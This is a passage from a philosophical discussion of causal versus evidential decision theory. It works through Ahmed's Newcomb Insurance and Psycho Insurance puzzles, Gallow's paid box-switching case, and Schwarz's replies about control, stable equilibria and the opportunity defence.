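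Ahmed had attacked the case for two-boxing more directly in his 2014 book. Weirich (2015), in a review of the book also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, sets out the principle Ahmed finds behind that case: an option is irrational if you know that, given your situation, some identifiable alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices, so it would be irrational to make one series of choices while knowing that another available series would have left you better off. Schwarz calls this version the Sequential Could-Have-Done-Better principle.

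Ahmed tests it with a problem called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After taking one box or both, but before opening the opaque one, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. She can bet that it was right, which wins $25 or loses $75, or that it was wrong, which wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that the predictor is right.

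| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage Casey is confident in the predictor, so she bets that it was right. At the first stage she knows she will do this. If she thinks it predicted one box, she expects $125 from taking one box and $25 from taking two, so she takes one. If she thinks it predicted two, she expects −$75 from taking one box and $25 from taking two, so she takes both.

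If she takes one box and bets "right", she would have made exactly $50 more by taking two and betting "wrong", whatever the prediction. Likewise, if she takes two and bets "right", she would have made exactly $50 more by taking one and betting "wrong", whatever the prediction. By following CDT, she therefore violates the sequential principle. Ahmed concludes that causalists have no good reason to keep the principle for single choices, and without it they lose their simplest argument for taking two boxes.

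Ahmed is arguing against the claim that it matters how things would have gone if one had acted otherwise, which the opportunity defence relies on. He isn't arguing from riches, since Eva takes one box, bets "right" and almost always gets $125, and Casey may do the same. Eva violates the sequential principle too, but she never claimed that what would have happened otherwise matters.

In the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz answers that the two principles have different motives. Under the first, Casey should make the most of her present situation. She doesn't now control her later choices, so she should treat them like another person's. Two prisoners who betray each other would have done better if both had kept quiet, but neither could have brought that about alone.

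Suppose Casey has decided to take one box and then bet "right", which would get her $125. If she changes only the first choice, she gets $25, because she will still bet "right". If she changes only the bet, she gets $75. She could get $175 only by changing both, and she never controls both at once. Weirich similarly distinguishes the options in a single decision, which an agent controls directly, from a sequence of options, which she controls only indirectly. On his view, a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational.

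The answer is persuasive, though Schwarz admits the case remains puzzling. Casey wants the same thing at both stages and learns nothing in between. He agrees that betting "right" would no longer be acceptable if she made the two choices simultaneously, at least when the predictor can't foresee how she will resolve her indecision. It seems odd that a short delay should make this bet acceptable. He replies that the delay matters because it takes away her control over the combination of choices.

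In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz shows that having this control can even make Casey poorer. He adds a fair coin, whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, to the first stage. If Casey could choose a whole plan, she could rationally settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong". Half the time she would find $100 in the opaque box, and she would average $75. Without that control, on the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, she takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125, which is $50 more than the plan's average. He explains this with the opportunity defence. With the same amount in the box, the plan would do at least as well as the separate choices, but the predictor leaves less money for people who can choose plans.

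Evidentialists can also use the appeal to control. If Casey may ignore a better sequence because she controls only her present choice, Eva may do the same in Newcomb Coin Toss.

### A guaranteed loss of 50 cents

In Psycho Insurance, the last puzzle in Ahmed's book, a causalist stands to lose money. An agent may press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press it, and pays her $1 if the predictor expected her not to. She may then bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

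| | Predicted pressing | Predicted not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet is a good one if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, so Casey knows that she will accept it. Let q be her probability that the predictor expected her to press the button. With the bet included:

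U(press) = −$0.50

U(don't press) = q × (−$1.50) + (1 − q) × $0.50 = $0.50 − $2.00 × q

Pressing the button is better when q is above one half. If Casey starts out 70% confident that the predictor expected her to press, not pressing is worth −$0.90 to her, so she presses, bets and loses 50 cents for certain. She could have kept her money by neither pressing nor betting. Eva doesn't press, accepts the bet and usually wins 50 cents.

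Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that Casey's 70% should change as she deliberates. As she becomes convinced that she won't press the button, she should also become convinced that the predictor expected this. Her first choice has three stable outcomes: pressing, worth −$0.50; not pressing, worth +$0.50; and perfect indecision, worth nothing. Schwarz prefers "best-equilibrium" CDT, which requires her to pick the best of these, so she doesn't press and avoids the loss. "Permissive" CDT allows any stable choice, including the one that loses 50 cents, and he counts this as a reason to reject it.

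He adds that pressing may not be stable after all. Suppose Casey is sure that she will press the button and that the predictor expected it. If she imagines not pressing, she may imagine still believing that the predictor expected her to press. She would then think the prediction wrong and not bet on it, and so break even instead of losing $1.50. Breaking even is better than losing 50 cents, so she has a reason not to press. Similarly, a two-boxer who imagines taking only the opaque box may picture herself knowingly taking an empty box, not one she believes is full.

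The first reply works, but it relies partly on EDT's way of valuing options. Best-equilibrium CDT ranks stable choices by their expected value on the supposition that the agent makes them, which for an ordinary option is V. The theory is still causal because it selects only stable options, and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem isn't stable. But the reply doesn't work for the Adversarial Offer. If the seller can foresee how indecision ends, that problem has no stable choice for the theory to select, so it is a harder case for Schwarz than Ahmed's case is.

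### Paying to switch boxes

A two-stage case of Gallow's, which Schwarz discusses alongside the Adversarial Offer, avoids this complication. The agent first takes one of three boxes, A, B, or C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. The contents depend on which box the predictor expected her to end up with.

| Predicted final box | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
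| A | $0 | +$100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | +$100 |
| C | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and Casey has taken box A. If she is going to keep it, A holds nothing and B holds $100, so switching would gain her $40 after the fee. If she is going to switch, A holds a bill for $100 and B holds nothing, so switching again leaves her $40 better off. Under CDT, she should therefore switch however her deliberation goes, and she loses $60. The same thing happens with B and C. Eva keeps her first box and breaks even.

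Schwarz can't say here that CDT gives no verdict on the costly choice, since switching is stable and CDT requires it. According to Schwarz, Gallow responds that a person at different times is like several people, who can each act rationally and still bring about a bad result for the group. Schwarz agrees that bad results needn't show irrational choices, but doesn't think the comparison explains this case. Groups get such results when their members want different things, whereas Casey cares about the same total at both stages.

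He prefers to say that the predictor favours evidentialists. When Casey and Eva both start with box A, Casey's contains a bill for $100 and Eva's is empty. Yet he concedes that, strictly speaking, causalists don't have worse options at the first stage, since everyone starts with three boxes, one with $100, one empty and one with a bill.

This concession matters for Wells's argument against EDT. Suppose evidentialists and causalists each take A, B and C first equally often. Then all three rows of the table come up equally often for both groups. The groups therefore seem to meet Wells's condition of equal circumstances, yet the causalists are $60 poorer. In 2020 Ahmed claimed to have a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and do worse, and Gallow's case looks like another. If Wells's condition were enough to make a comparison fair, the reasoning that led him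 to give up EDT would also count against CDT.

Wells could reply by tightening the condition to require that the agents' choices neither affect their circumstances nor, at the outset, give evidence about them. At the start of Newcomb Coin Toss, the agent's choices give no evidence about the box, whereas in Gallow's case the box she ends up with is excellent evidence of where the money is. Wells would have an independent reason for the change, since Bales showed that the two sides disagree about whether a causal or an evidential connection makes a comparison unfair. The stricter condition would exclude Gallow's case, the Adversarial Offer and Newcomb's problem itself.
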